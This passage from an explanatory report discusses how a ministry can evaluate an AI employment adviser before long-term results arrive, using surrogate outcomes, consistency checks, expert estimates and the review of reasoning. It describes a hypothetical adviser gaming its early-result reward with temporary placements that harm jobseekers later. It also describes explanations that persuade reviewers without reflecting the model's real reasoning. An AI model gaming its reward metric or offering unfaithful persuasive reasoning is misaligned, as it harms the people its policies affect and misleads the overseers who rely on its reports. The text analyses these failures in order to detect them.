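With the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues could also check their assumptions. Among people with the same results in the first six quarters, later results differed by only 0.4 points between those in the programme and those outside it, which is consistent with Prentice's condition. With only one quarter of data, the difference was 5.2 points and the condition clearly failed. The method also assumes that early results predict later ones in the same way in Riverside as in the other counties. That assumption failed the test even with six quarters of data, although the estimate was still accurate.

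A ministry using the method in practice would not yet have the later results, so it could test neither assumption. If it dropped Prentice's condition, it could conclude from six quarters of data only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Such a library would be a reasonable basis for early estimates of the effects of job programmes much like GAIN.

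### Aiming at the early result

A surrogate that works well for measuring policies can fail once an adviser starts choosing policies to improve its value. Suppose the ministry uses the formula from the coaching example to predict employment after five years, and rewards the adviser when the prediction is high. The adviser finds a third option, placing people in temporary jobs that last just over a year.

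| Policy in type B | In work after one year | Predicted after five years | Actual after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Coaching | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Temporary placements | 60% | 60% | 48% |

The placements put an extra 20 people in every 100 into work after one year. But only 4 of those 20 are in work after five years, fewer than if they had kept looking for something better. The policy with the best early result is therefore the worst in the long run, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A check after one year would confirm the adviser's forecast of 60%, and nobody would learn of the harm for another four years.

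Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem at online platforms as "metric gaming". A company might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. More people are then active on day 7, but activity on day 7 no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

The workshop's participants thought that a change's short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In one analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. One exception comes from Facebook, which removed some quality controls, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

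This evidence is only mildly reassuring for a ministry. Two months is short compared with the life of a policy, and most of the experiments probably tested small changes to a familiar product. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have less evidence on whether surrogates work for harmful changes. The participants warned that surrogate estimates often have misleadingly narrow intervals, because the intervals don't allow for the assumptions being wrong.

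They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows what such a check can include. Once the late outcomes are in, researchers compare the effects they estimated and the policies they would have chosen using the surrogate with those based on the real outcomes. The employment ministry could do this by following a random sample of jobseekers for five years and keeping the adviser's reward separate from the early measure in the meantime.

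### Looking for contradictions

Some checks need no outcome. If an adviser says there is a 70% chance that a district will reach the threshold and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knew.

Researchers asked GPT-4 for sets of related forecasts and checked whether they were consistent. In 10.9% of cases, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100%. Rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. The model did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, with serious violations in 58.8% of cases. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects.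 In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

These models are old, and newer ones may well contradict themselves less. But even highly skilled models can be inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, and found rare positions where rotating the board drastically changed its estimate of who would win, even though the rotation didn't affect the game.

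A ministry can use similar checks on policy forecasts. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a recession at 30%. It gives a coached district a 40% chance of reaching the threshold in a recession and an 80% chance otherwise. Its overall forecast for the district should then be

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%.

If the AI gives 80% when asked directly, the ministry knows before the programme starts that something is wrong, but not which of the four numbers to change.

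Paleka and colleagues examined whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They ran ten kinds of check and measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The most informative check was whether the forecast that two events would both happen equalled the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Across the forecasters tested, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Checking whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100% was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, forecasters who broke this second rule more were, if anything, more accurate.

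These correlations come from a small selection of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably on other checks or against the actual outcomes.

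The employment adviser would also pass. Two of its four forecasts are ten points too low, but the ministry can't use logic to check them against anything it knows. The adviser could repeat them in any wording and combine them correctly into national averages without contradicting itself.

### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

Experts may have knowledge about a missing outcome that logic alone can't supply. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgement to study predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. Of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation, 1,429 had no usable outcome, most because doctors had withdrawn life support in the expectation of a poor recovery, and the rest because of another event such as organ failure. Three to five experts read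 each of these patients' case summaries and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment.

The table shows three of the models that Shen and colleagues trained. AUC again measures discrimination, and the last column gives the average distance between the model's probability and the experts'.

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
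|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The first model gave patients with unknown outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. An evaluator who looked only at AUC would have missed this and thought the three models equally good. A prediction could matter most for these patients, since their families might rely partly on it when deciding whether to continue treatment.

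But moving the models closer to the experts made their predictions worse on cases with known outcomes. With heavy weight on the experts, the Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. With moderate weight, it was still slightly worse than the score of about 0.22 from predicting the average recovery rate, 68%, for every patient.

Nobody can say how far the experts were right. They may have noticed signs of poor recovery that the models' few early measurements did not capture, but they may also have been too pessimistic if they had learned from hospitals where doctors usually withdrew treatment from such patients. Shen and colleagues state that the estimates are not the truth and present the choice between the models as a trade-off.

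The ministry could ask labour-market experts what coaching would do in type B. If they said 48% would be in work, the adviser's forecast of 40% would need checking, and a small lottery in type B would be a sensible next step. If the experts also said 40%, the ministry would have learned little, because the experts might have used the same incomplete records as the adviser.

### Good reasoning or good results?

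The case for judging advice by its reasoning is strong. A programme with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, so a minister who dismissed the adviser after each failure would be punishing bad luck. Results also arrive too late to help with the current decision. Helzner adds that a score based on outcomes leaves out what the decision maker knew and wanted at the time. The alternative to scoring by outcomes, a list of correct choices drawn up by experts, is expensive and depends on which experts the evaluators ask.

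Helzner instead measures how closely a system's choices follow its own expected values, on a scale from choosing at random to always taking the option it rates highest. This requires no outcomes, but at realistic sample sizes evaluators can infer little from the choices about the beliefs and values behind them. A system could therefore score very well while holding false beliefs. The employment adviser would, because it always recommends the plan it expects to put more people in work but is wrong about which plan that is.

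Reading the adviser's explanation can catch more than this. A reviewer may find an arithmetic error, a study that doesn't exist or an alternative the adviser never considered. She can also test the explanation, since a language model's written explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer. For example, she might ask why it expects employment in type A to fall from 60% last year to 50% without coaching. If the adviser says the reason is a coming slump, she can tell it to assume there will be no slump and ask again. If the forecast stays at 50%, the slump wasn't the real reason for it.

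A persuasive adviser supplies plausible reasoning even when it is mistaken. Suppose a reviewer thinks a forecast is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that right forecasts come with a convincing argument 95% of the time. If wrong forecasts come with one only 30% of the time, a convincing argument raises the chance that the forecast is right from 50% to 76%. If the figure for wrong forecasts is 90%, the chance rises only to 51%. Developers who train an adviser to win reviewers' approval could push that figure from 30% towards 90% without making the adviser any more accurate.

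When a ministry tests the adviser on unpublished trials, it can also test its reviewers' judgement by asking them to rate the argument for each forecast before the results appear. If they find the arguments for the wrong forecasts about as convincing as those for the right ones, their approval is very weak evidence that a forecast is right. If they find the arguments for the right forecasts more convincing, the ministry has some reason to rely on their judgement for similar policies whose results it won't see for years.
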